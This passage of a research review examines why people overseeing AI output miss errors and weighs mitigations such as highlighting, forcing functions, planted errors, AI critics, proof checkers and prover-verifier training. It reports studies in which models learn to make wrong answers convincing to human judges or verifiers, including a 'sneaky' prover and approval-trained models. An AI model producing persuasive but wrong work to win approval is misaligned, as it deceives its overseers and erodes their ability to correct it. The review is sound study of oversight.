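Extra time should help both an overloaded reviewer and one who was skipping checks to save time, so improvement with extra time doesn't show which problem the reviewer had. Expertise could help with all four causes, so the higher success rate of skilled programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* doesn't show why the others missed defects.

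Raising the stakes is more informative, if the experimenter counts all the errors. If the manager gets a bonus for catching invented citations, she may catch the one on page 4 but miss the flaw in the rota argument instead. That would suggest she had no spare attention and only shifted what she had from the argument to the citations. If she catches both, she had been holding back some effort.

### Overload and overtrust together

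Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the job requires, usually because the system seems to be working well. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as approving a wrong figure because the model supplied it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because the model didn't flag it.

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They concluded that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention.

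So overload and overtrust can together cause a single miss. A manager who is checking a model's report while answering emails and covering for a colleague has to neglect something. She will probably neglect whatever seems to be going well, and if she trusts the model, that will be the report. With fewer emails or less trust, she might have caught the error. The pathologists who moved closer to the AI's estimate under a countdown fit this account, though nobody measured their load.

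Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Missing knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. But their review predates chatbots and covers fields such as aviation, where an operator typically watches instruments or receives alerts, which is rather different from reading a ten-page argument.

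### When skipping a check is reasonable

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats accepting a wrong AI answer as a choice. In this account, people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they would gain, and rely on the AI when the effort doesn't seem worthwhile.

In a simple version of this calculation, a check is worth making if

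$$p \times q \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the check would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss if the error gets through and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose the manager's time costs $60 an hour, so a two-minute search costs $2. A search exposes an invented citation 90% of the time, and each one that gets through costs the hospital $100 in corrections and embarrassment.

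| Situation | Chance of error she assumes | Loss she counts | Saving she expects | Should she skip the $2 check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of citations are invented, and she knows it | 5% | $100 | $4.50 | No |
| A better model invents 1%, and she knows it | 1% | $100 | $0.90 | Yes |
| 5% are invented, but she believes it is 1% | 1% | $100 | $0.90 | No, though it seems sensible to her |
| 5% are invented, but other people bear 80% of the loss | 5% | $20 | $0.90 | Yes for her, no for the hospital |

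A deadline can also make skipping reasonable. If she has half an hour for 120 claims, a two-minute check of this citation takes time away from a claim that might matter more. The cost of the check is then the value of the one she gives up, which may be well over $2.

The two bottom rows show why a reviewer's choice to skip a check can be a mistake even if she carefully weighs the effort against the benefit. If she underestimates how often the model errs, she trusts it too much and underestimates the benefit of checking. Overtrust and deliberate skipping can therefore occur together.

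A reviewer can also have the right numbers and still skip the check because other people would bear the consequences of an error. Courts sometimes hold the organization responsible for those consequences. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information. An employer could similarly hold reviewers responsible for errors they pass, but that would also encourage them to flag too much.

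### Do people catch more errors when it pays?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose the true exit of a maze from four options, with a simulated AI offering suggestions that were right 80% of the time. To limit the influence of trust, they avoided describing the AI in human terms and didn't state its accuracy, though participants saw it make mistakes in practice rounds.

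When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced this overreliance, because a wrong route visibly ran through a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help. In a small exploratory study, the experimenters coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

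These results fit both overload and a choice to save effort, since a large maze takes more working memory and a highlighted route takes less. The study of bonuses better separates the two explanations. In it, 114 people solved large mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The money didn't make the mazes easier, so some of the misses at one cent must have come from people who could have checked more carefully.

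In another of the studies, participants were willing to give up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium-sized maze than in a small one, which suggests they valued the help more when it saved more work. However, little was at stake in these mazes, some participants enjoyed them, and a flaw in a report is rarely as easy to see as a route drawn through a wall.

Raising the stakes doesn't always make people more accurate. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants stood to lose money. They spent 40% longer on their initial decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate overall. A cost-benefit account can explain the extra effort but not the worse results. Perhaps worrying about the loss took up some of their attention.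 If so, higher stakes can add to a reviewer's load.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In one experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

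| When participants consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |

With a bonus and feedback, participants' signal detection sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious of everything. Many of those who had neither could probably have caught more errors, so overload and missing knowledge probably don't fully explain the errors they missed. But the experiment can't separate overtrust from deliberate skipping, because the bonus gave participants more reason to check and the feedback showed them the chatbot's mistakes. Even with both, participants followed 58% of the wrong answers they received.

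The same experiment suggests that people misjudge the chance of error. Participants were more confident on puzzles where the chatbot was available (82%) than on one where it wasn't (78%), and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot's answers were right or wrong. People who are equally sure of right and wrong answers can't direct their checks to where they are most needed.

### Does long use of AI make people worse overseers?

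So far we have treated the reviewer's skill as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it declines as she uses AI agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when they have to step in. On this view, overload and missing knowledge would become linked over time, because a manager who stopped analysing staffing data herself would find the rota argument less familiar and need more working memory to check it.

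Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Overseeing an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject.
2. Extended use of AI weakens these abilities.
3. People who oversee agents for a long time therefore get worse at catching errors.
4. If developers train models on these people's approvals, the models may learn to produce work that is easy to approve without scrutiny.

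The claim that AI use weakens people's abilities has the most direct evidence, though little of it concerns oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Shaw and Nave describe as evidence that relying on AI recommendations can make doctors worse at diagnosis without AI. The doctors' task was close to a reviewer's because they were looking for abnormalities, but in patients rather than in AI output. Because the study was observational, it also can't rule out the effects of other changes in the clinics.

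*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises two more of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues rely on. In a study of 666 people, Gerlich found that heavy AI users tended to have weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also be more likely to use AI heavily. Kosmyna and colleagues found that when people who had written essays with a language model later wrote without it, they did worse than people who had never used one. This is better evidence that using AI has an after-effect, although the study tested writing rather than reviewing AI output.

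*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly reports that students retained less knowledge from mathematics problems when generative AI was available. But failing to learn a skill is different from losing one, and experienced reviewers already have the skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant and then took a test alone, a design better suited to showing cause. A similar experiment with experienced reviewers could show whether using AI makes them lose skills.

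The claim that weaker abilities lead to worse oversight is mostly an inference. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts show that oversight is imperfect, but not that the same people used to do it better. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* do show a change over time, but nobody counted the defects those reviewers missed. A direct test would run for months and check whether people who oversee agents catch fewer planted errors than people who do the same work without them.

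Mitchell and colleagues say the effect on training is possible. An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives this some support, since people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after its developers trained it to win approval. But the evaluators in that experiment were short of time, not worn down by months of using AI.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The contrast with search engines is a good reason to expect a heavier load, but it doesn't show that people's abilities decline, which is what the objection disputes.

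Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations depend on the abilities that AI use weakens, and that no interface can fix the fatigue of approving actions for hours. They still need to show that AI use weakens those abilities, but their point about fatigue doesn't depend on that.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the remaining objection, that well-aligned AI systems won't need human oversight, by arguing that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances and that existing rules require oversight now. They add that training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward fluent, agreeable answers over correct ones. Their case against relying on alignment doesn't depend on AI use lastingly harming people's skills, because inattentive people can give bad feedback from the start.

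### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why reviewers miss errors, an experimenter could give them AI-generated reports and vary their mental load and the presence of errors independently. Some reviewers would remember a string of digits while they read. Each report would have a correct version and versions with an invented citation or an invalid step, so the experimenter could count false alarms as well as misses. Reviewers could search freely, and software would record which sources they opened. Some would earn a bonus for accuracy, and a separate group would learn that the model had done badly on earlier reports.

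| What the records show about a missed citation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers didn't search for it, but more do so when offered a bonus | The check wasn't worth its cost |
| Reviewers didn't search for it, but more do so after learning of the model's errors | Overtrust |
| Reviewers searched and missed the problem mainly when they also had digits to remember | Overload |
| Reviewers searched and missed the problem even without the digits and with a bonus | Missing knowledge |

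More than one cause could still be at work. If reviewers searched less only when they had digits to remember, the load would have led them to skip checks, and the bonus would show whether they could have checked anyway. Telling reviewers about the model's errors would also change how useful a rational reviewer expects checking to be, so the experimenter would need to ask beforehand how often they expected the model to be wrong.

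Most research records too little to tell these causes apart. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None examined both scepticism and verification, so the studies can't show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer had doubted it and decided not to check.

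Three studies gave people AI output that contained errors, but none isolated the effect of cognitive load. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged answers that an AI had extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. They could consult either the whole article, three relevant passages or an AI's explanation. The study measured workload but did not vary it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* tracked how participants behaved during tasks with planted misinformation, such as planning a trip to Copenhagen, but did not vary load either. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* varied both the length and the correctness of answers, but longer answers took more time as well as more effort, so the effects of time and load can't be separated.

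Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments comes closer. They gave 485 people the same kind of puzzles and set a 30-second countdown for about half of the participants. They also varied whether the chatbot was right and recorded who consulted it.

| When participants consulted the chatbot | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its answer when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |

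The countdown didn't make people follow more wrong answers, unlike the timer in Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles. It seems to have made them follow fewer right ones, though the difference between its effects on right and wrong answers could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Some participants may also have run out of time before entering the chatbot's answer.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, and the countdown didn't noticeably change this. If a shortage of attention makes trusting people especially complacent, we might expect the countdown to have widened the gap between them and less trusting people. But the condition Parasuraman and Manzey identified was several competing tasks, not a countdown. Shaw and Nave also recorded whether people consulted the chatbot, but not whether they checked its answers.

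A search of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no experiment that varied load and errors separately, had people review a model's output, and recorded what they checked. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, for example in medical journals.

In *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Glinkowski (2026) studies how cognitive load affects young adults' judgement of AI-generated statements. Instead of recruiting participants, Glinkowski had a language model answer as if it were various young adults. To impose a high load, Glinkowski gave the model extra tasks first, such as writing a sentence in reverse word order, and its accuracy fell. A language model doesn't have a human working memory, and Glinkowski warns against treating the results as direct evidence about real young adults.

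## Ways to reduce the load on reviewers, and what they cost

The hospital manager still has half an hour to check a report with 120 checkable claims. Her employer could buy software that flags doubtful passages, require her to work out her own answer before she reads the AI's, reorganise her day, or automate some of the checking. Each method takes time or money, and some help her catch one error but make her more likely to miss another.

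### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting saves a reviewer the work of deciding where to look. The manager can check only 15 claims, and sorting all 120 by risk would take ten of her 30 minutes. Software could do the sorting before she opens the report.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) compared four displays to test how much detail the highlighting should give. Twelve people read AI responses about fictional company documents and had five minutes to answer three multiple-choice questions on each response. They could open the documents to check. Some responses contained a sentence that contradicted the documents, a sentence that the documents didn't support, or one of each. Everyone used all four displays, for a total of 960 trials.

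| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and short explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting worked better than no highlighting, but the differences between the three could be due to chance, so the second colour and the explanations may have added nothing. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. Kamei and colleagues call this mismatch a performance-perception gap. An employer who chose a display by asking staff which they liked would probably pay for explanations that had no measurable benefit in this test.

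The explanations may have replaced some checking. Participants opened the documents about 12 times per 20 responses with two colours, but 9 times when they also had explanations, and some said that the explanations let them answer immediately. The evidence that the displays differed in how often participants opened the documents is weak (p = 0.06). People who finished within the time limit took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. Workload ratings did not clearly differ. The experiment measured correct answers to a quiz, so it doesn't show how highlighting affected misses and false alarms.

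The software in this experiment was also unusually accurate. It marked all 104 hallucinated sentences and wrongly marked only 19 of 501 correct ones, perhaps because GPT-5 both wrote the responses and looked for the errors. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels on 10 of 20 further responses. Participants correctly answered 78.6% of the questions about those 10 and 90.0% of the questions about the other 10. Wrong highlighting may therefore have cancelled most of the benefit, although the two sets had different questions and this test always came last.

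An earlier experiment used more realistic work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes how researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture gave Accenture's research staff ChatGPT text to use in two executive summaries. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 people took part. One group saw plain text, a second saw likely errors highlighted and omissions listed below the text, and a third also saw highlighting on text that was probably correct. The researchers call the marks "friction" because they are meant to interrupt quick, uncritical reading.

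| | No marks | Errors and omissions marked | Correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | No significant increase | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | No significant increase | 61% |

People without marks missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second. Marks helped much more with omissions, probably because nothing in a text points to what it leaves out. But these omissions were items from the prompt, which software can find by comparing the prompt with the response. That comparison wouldn't reveal a missing legal precedent that the prompt never mentioned.

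Marking correct text took a lot of extra time and brought no clear benefit. The article doesn't report false alarms or cognitive load. The tool was still hypothetical and people helped to produce its highlighting, so a fully automatic version might do worse. Chakraborty is an executive at Accenture, which has a commercial interest in such tools.

### When software leaves an error unmarked

One common way to find doubtful passages is to have a model answer the same question several times. If the answers disagree, the software treats the claim as uncertain. This doesn't work when the model makes the same false claim every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty for separate passages, notes this limitation and warns that people may assume unhighlighted text is safe.

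Suppose a report contains 10 false claims, and the manager would catch half of them without highlighting. With highlighting, she catches 90% of the false claims that the software marks. But she pays less attention to the unmarked text, so she catches only 20% of the false claims in it.

| False claims the software marks | False claims she catches (of 10) |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 5.0 |
| 80% | 7.6 |
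| 60% | 6.2 |
| 40% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 3.4 |

With these numbers, highlighting helps only if the software marks more than about 43% of the false claims. Nobody knows how much attention reviewers actually lose. The MIT and Accenture researchers left some planted errors unmarked, which could have allowed them to measure the loss, but their article doesn't report results for those errors separately.

Highlighting can also make an answer look more trustworthy. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that link facts in an AI's answer to the same facts in the question. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. Half saw highlights, and the rest saw the same kind of answers without them.

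| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Sensitivity (approximate) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Criterion (approximate) | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The highlights saved time and reduced false alarms, but misses rose from 28% to 45%. Most of the change was in the criterion, meaning that students became more willing to accept answers. They may have taken the highlights as evidence that an answer was right, although the highlights showed only that it used facts from the question. Overall accuracy would still rise wherever fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong, so an employer who measured only accuracy would probably conclude that the tool helped.

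### Showing search results beside the answer

Search results give reviewers evidence as well as a place to look. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people in the United States rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination and three contained a major one. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the top three Google results. A third group had to search for themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found.

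| Average accuracy rating | Answer only | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Giving participants search results lowered their ratings of hallucinations but not of correct answers, much as a warning did in the researchers' earlier experiment. Those who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher. The gap in ratings between correct answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.32 points with no search to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with participants' own searches. Even so, the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the scale's midpoint.

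The supplied search results helped participants catch hallucinations about as well as a search they had to do themselves, and they save a busy reviewer the trouble of searching. However, about nine in ten sets of results in the experiment contained a correct answer, while a search for an obscure claim about nurse staffing might return nothing useful. The experiment also required the third group to search. Many real reviewers would skip that step, just as most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened the links beside their answers.

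Search results lowered people's overall rating of the AI from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5, which gives companies a reason not to show evidence that exposes their products' errors. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may also have contributed to the drop, but they did not manipulate or measure cognitive load.

### Making reviewers think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason before they can accept an AI's answer. For example, the manager might have to write down what the rota data show before the software shows her the report's conclusion, so that she has her own conclusion to compare with the AI's. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people working against a timer followed poor AI advice less often when they had to answer first.

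With written answers, people can also combine their own text with the AI's. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people at a large company to answer eight questions each about its staff policies. Each question came with a policy document and an AI reply, and half of the replies were hallucinations. Participants could edit or replace the AI's reply.

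The researchers tried three forcing functions. Some participants had to write their own reply before they saw the AI's. Others had to read the policy document first, and the rest saw highlighting on passages that resembled the AI's reply. Each participant had one forcing function for half of the tasks and none for the other half.

None of the aids significantly reduced the damage from hallucinations. On a six-point scale, the quality of the final replies averaged 5.77 when the AI's reply was accurate and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. The same four questions always came with hallucinations, so those questions being harder may explain some of the drop. The aids may have improved replies slightly overall, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

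The experiment had little statistical power to detect a reduction in misses. Participants used the AI's reply in only about 13% of the tasks where it was a hallucination, or roughly 18 of 136. With so few cases spread over three kinds of aid, even a helpful aid might not have produced a significant result.

Some participants also pasted the AI's wrong reply next to the right one. One participant's final answer told an employee that of course they could use the company credit card for a hotel on a personal trip, then correctly said to book with a personal card. Another participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's invented answer and used it.

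Writing a reply first takes effort, and one participant complained that editing is easier than starting from scratch. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested lighter prompts in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One prompt made people identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, and the other asked what would happen if an important step changed. Participants got one prompt, both or neither.

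People given the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work less often than people given the what-if prompt. But neither group differed reliably from people given no prompt, and accuracy was lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such prompts help. Overall workload ratings were similar in all four groups, so the prompts didn't seem to add much load.

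### Smaller batches, breaks and planted errors

An employer can also change how reviewers work. Most of the evidence for the changes below comes from tasks other than checking AI output, so their benefit for AI reports is partly a guess.

| Change | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | People reviewing human-written code found more defects in small changes and often in files that came first | More sessions to organise, and a risk of separating related claims |
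| Breaks | A half-hour break helped people in Mackworth's clock test | Time, and possibly losing track of an argument |
| Rotation between reviewers | An inference from the decline in detection during long watches | The new reviewer must read what came before |
| Planted errors | Experiments on rare targets, and feedback on faulty AI-written programs | Time spent catching and removing them |

Smaller batches suit lists of independent claims, such as citations, but they can make logical errors harder to find. If two managers each take a random half of the 120 claims, the same manager will see both sides of a given contradiction only about half of the time, and all three parts of the rota argument only about a quarter of the time. Dividing the report by argument would be better, even if that makes the batches uneven.

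Breaks are easy to arrange. Mackworth's result may not apply to a report, whose text stays on the page, but a break should still help if the manager is tired. She should probably take it after finishing an argument, because otherwise she may forget the condition on page 2 before she reaches page 9.

Planted errors are false claims that the employer adds to a report and removes after the review. They make errors more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and they let the employer measure how many errors a reviewer misses. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

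Suppose the manager reviews a report from the better model, with two false claims among 200. At her stricter criterion, she misses about 48% of the false claims and flags four true ones. Her employer now adds eight false claims to the report, so about one claim in 20 is false again. If she returns to her old criterion, she misses 20% of the false claims but flags about 20 true ones.

| | Real errors missed (of 2) | Planted errors caught (of 8) | True claims flagged |
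|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 1.0 | – | 4 |
| Eight planted errors | 0.4 | 6.4 | 20 |

The reviewer catches about half an error more per report but has about 23 more flags to deal with, which takes about 45 minutes at two minutes per flag. This might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for a routine staffing report. Planting errors also won't help much if she misses errors because she can no longer tell true claims from false ones.

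In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers working with AI output fixed more silent defects after learning how their first programs had performed, though practice may explain part of the improvement. An employer could plant errors to give similar feedback on ordinary work, where nobody knows at the time how many real errors a reviewer has missed. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones.

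### Tests, citation lookup and AI critics

Software can do some checks so that reviewers don't have to. For code, tests run a program and compare the result with a known answer. They produce few false alarms if the expected answers are right, but they miss any fault that no test covers. If the agent that left refunds out of the gym's billing program also writes the tests, it may leave refunds out of those too.

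Citation lookup works similarly. Software searches publication databases for every reference and compares the title, authors and journal with the results. Suppose a report has 20 citations and the software can't find six of them, four that are invented and two that are genuine but obscure. At two minutes each, the manager needs 12 minutes to check those six instead of 40 to check all 20. ACL's organisers and GPTZero combined software and people in this way to find invented citations that reviewers had missed.

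Looking up a citation shows only that the publication exists. The publication may not support the claim it is cited for, so someone still has to read the relevant passage. The software must also compare the citation's details with those of the publication it finds, since some of the invented NeurIPS citations linked to a different paper.

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To test it, they paid people to insert subtle bugs. Other contractors then reviewed the code, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python.

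CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, the combined reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not measure cognitive load. They attribute the contractors' misses mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

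Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The reviewer has to clear these false alarms, but a critic can save time even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a critic reads the better model's report, which has two false claims in 200. It flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, or about 12 claims. Only 15% of those flags are correct, but the manager can check all 12 in 24 minutes, while checking all 200 claims would take her almost seven hours. False claims are also much more common among the flagged claims than in the whole report, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker while she checks them.

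By the same calculation, the critic misses 0.2 false claims per report, and the manager now has little reason to look for them. A critic built on the model that wrote the report may share its mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it answered yes.

CriticGPT is old, so its rates of caught and invented bugs are a poor guide to current critics. In the more recent FactReview experiment from 2026, machine-written reports helped reviewers of scientific papers find more issues in less time. At the software company He and colleagues studied, AI tools came to review most code changes, and the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, but nobody measured how much the tools contributed to that.

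### Proof checkers

A proof checker can spare reviewers from following an argument step by step. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If the ten-step derivation with an invalid fourth step were written in Lean, the checker would reject that step even if the conclusion were believable enough to mislead a human reader.

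Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose the agent that wrote the billing program also proves that the program "returns the sum of all approved charges". The proof can be valid even though the program ignores refunds, because the statement leaves them out.

The mistake can be harder to see. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtracting 80 from 60 gives 0. If the formal statement uses natural numbers to define a balance as charges minus refunds, a program that never puts a member in credit will satisfy it. A member with a $60 charge this month and an $80 refund from last month will see a balance of zero, even though the gym owes her $20.

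A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other. If they include the same charge being both approved and cancelled, when the definitions allow only one status, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. The reviewer also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on unproved placeholders or extra axioms, though Lean can list these.

Reading a short statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading a long proof, and doesn't require the reviewer to keep the whole argument in working memory. But errors in a short statement can still be hard to spot. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions, which are also short formal statements of what a program should do. A reviewer who trusts the checker may be even less inclined to question the statement.

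Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid step, but they also reject incomplete proofs of true conclusions. Somebody has to translate the argument into Lean, and may also have to fill gaps that a human expert would have accepted. Proof checkers are most useful for mathematics and for software with a precise specification. For the staffing report, a checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated premises, but not that the wards lost those nurses.

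### Training models to write answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a GPT-4 model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the training.

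The researchers then trained two models together, a prover that wrote solutions and a much smaller verifier that judged whether they were correct. The prover earned a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that it also rated highly. In each round the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the prover against it.

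The verifiers became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge. By the end, the helpful solutions were correct more often than the original model's, and people could check them about as well. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. All the human judges had the same 45-second limit, and nobody measured their cognitive load.

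This training avoids one problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a model could earn approval by making wrong answers more convincing. Here the helpful prover is supposed to be both convincing and correct. But developers have to know the right answers in advance, which is much easier for school mathematics than for hospital reports.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". This loss can be worthwhile if reviewers catch enough of the additional errors. Suppose one model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, so 30 get through. A model with more readable answers gets 100 wrong, but reviewers catch 80%, so only 20 get through. The reviewers then have 80 errors to correct instead of 20, which takes more time.

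*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem as accurately as it can and a second model translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. In the experiments, this made solutions more readable without reducing the system's accuracy. The translation has to be faithful, because if the second model corrected an error, the reviewer would not learn that the original solution was wrong. The researchers did not measure how much the translations help human reviewers, and left that to future work.
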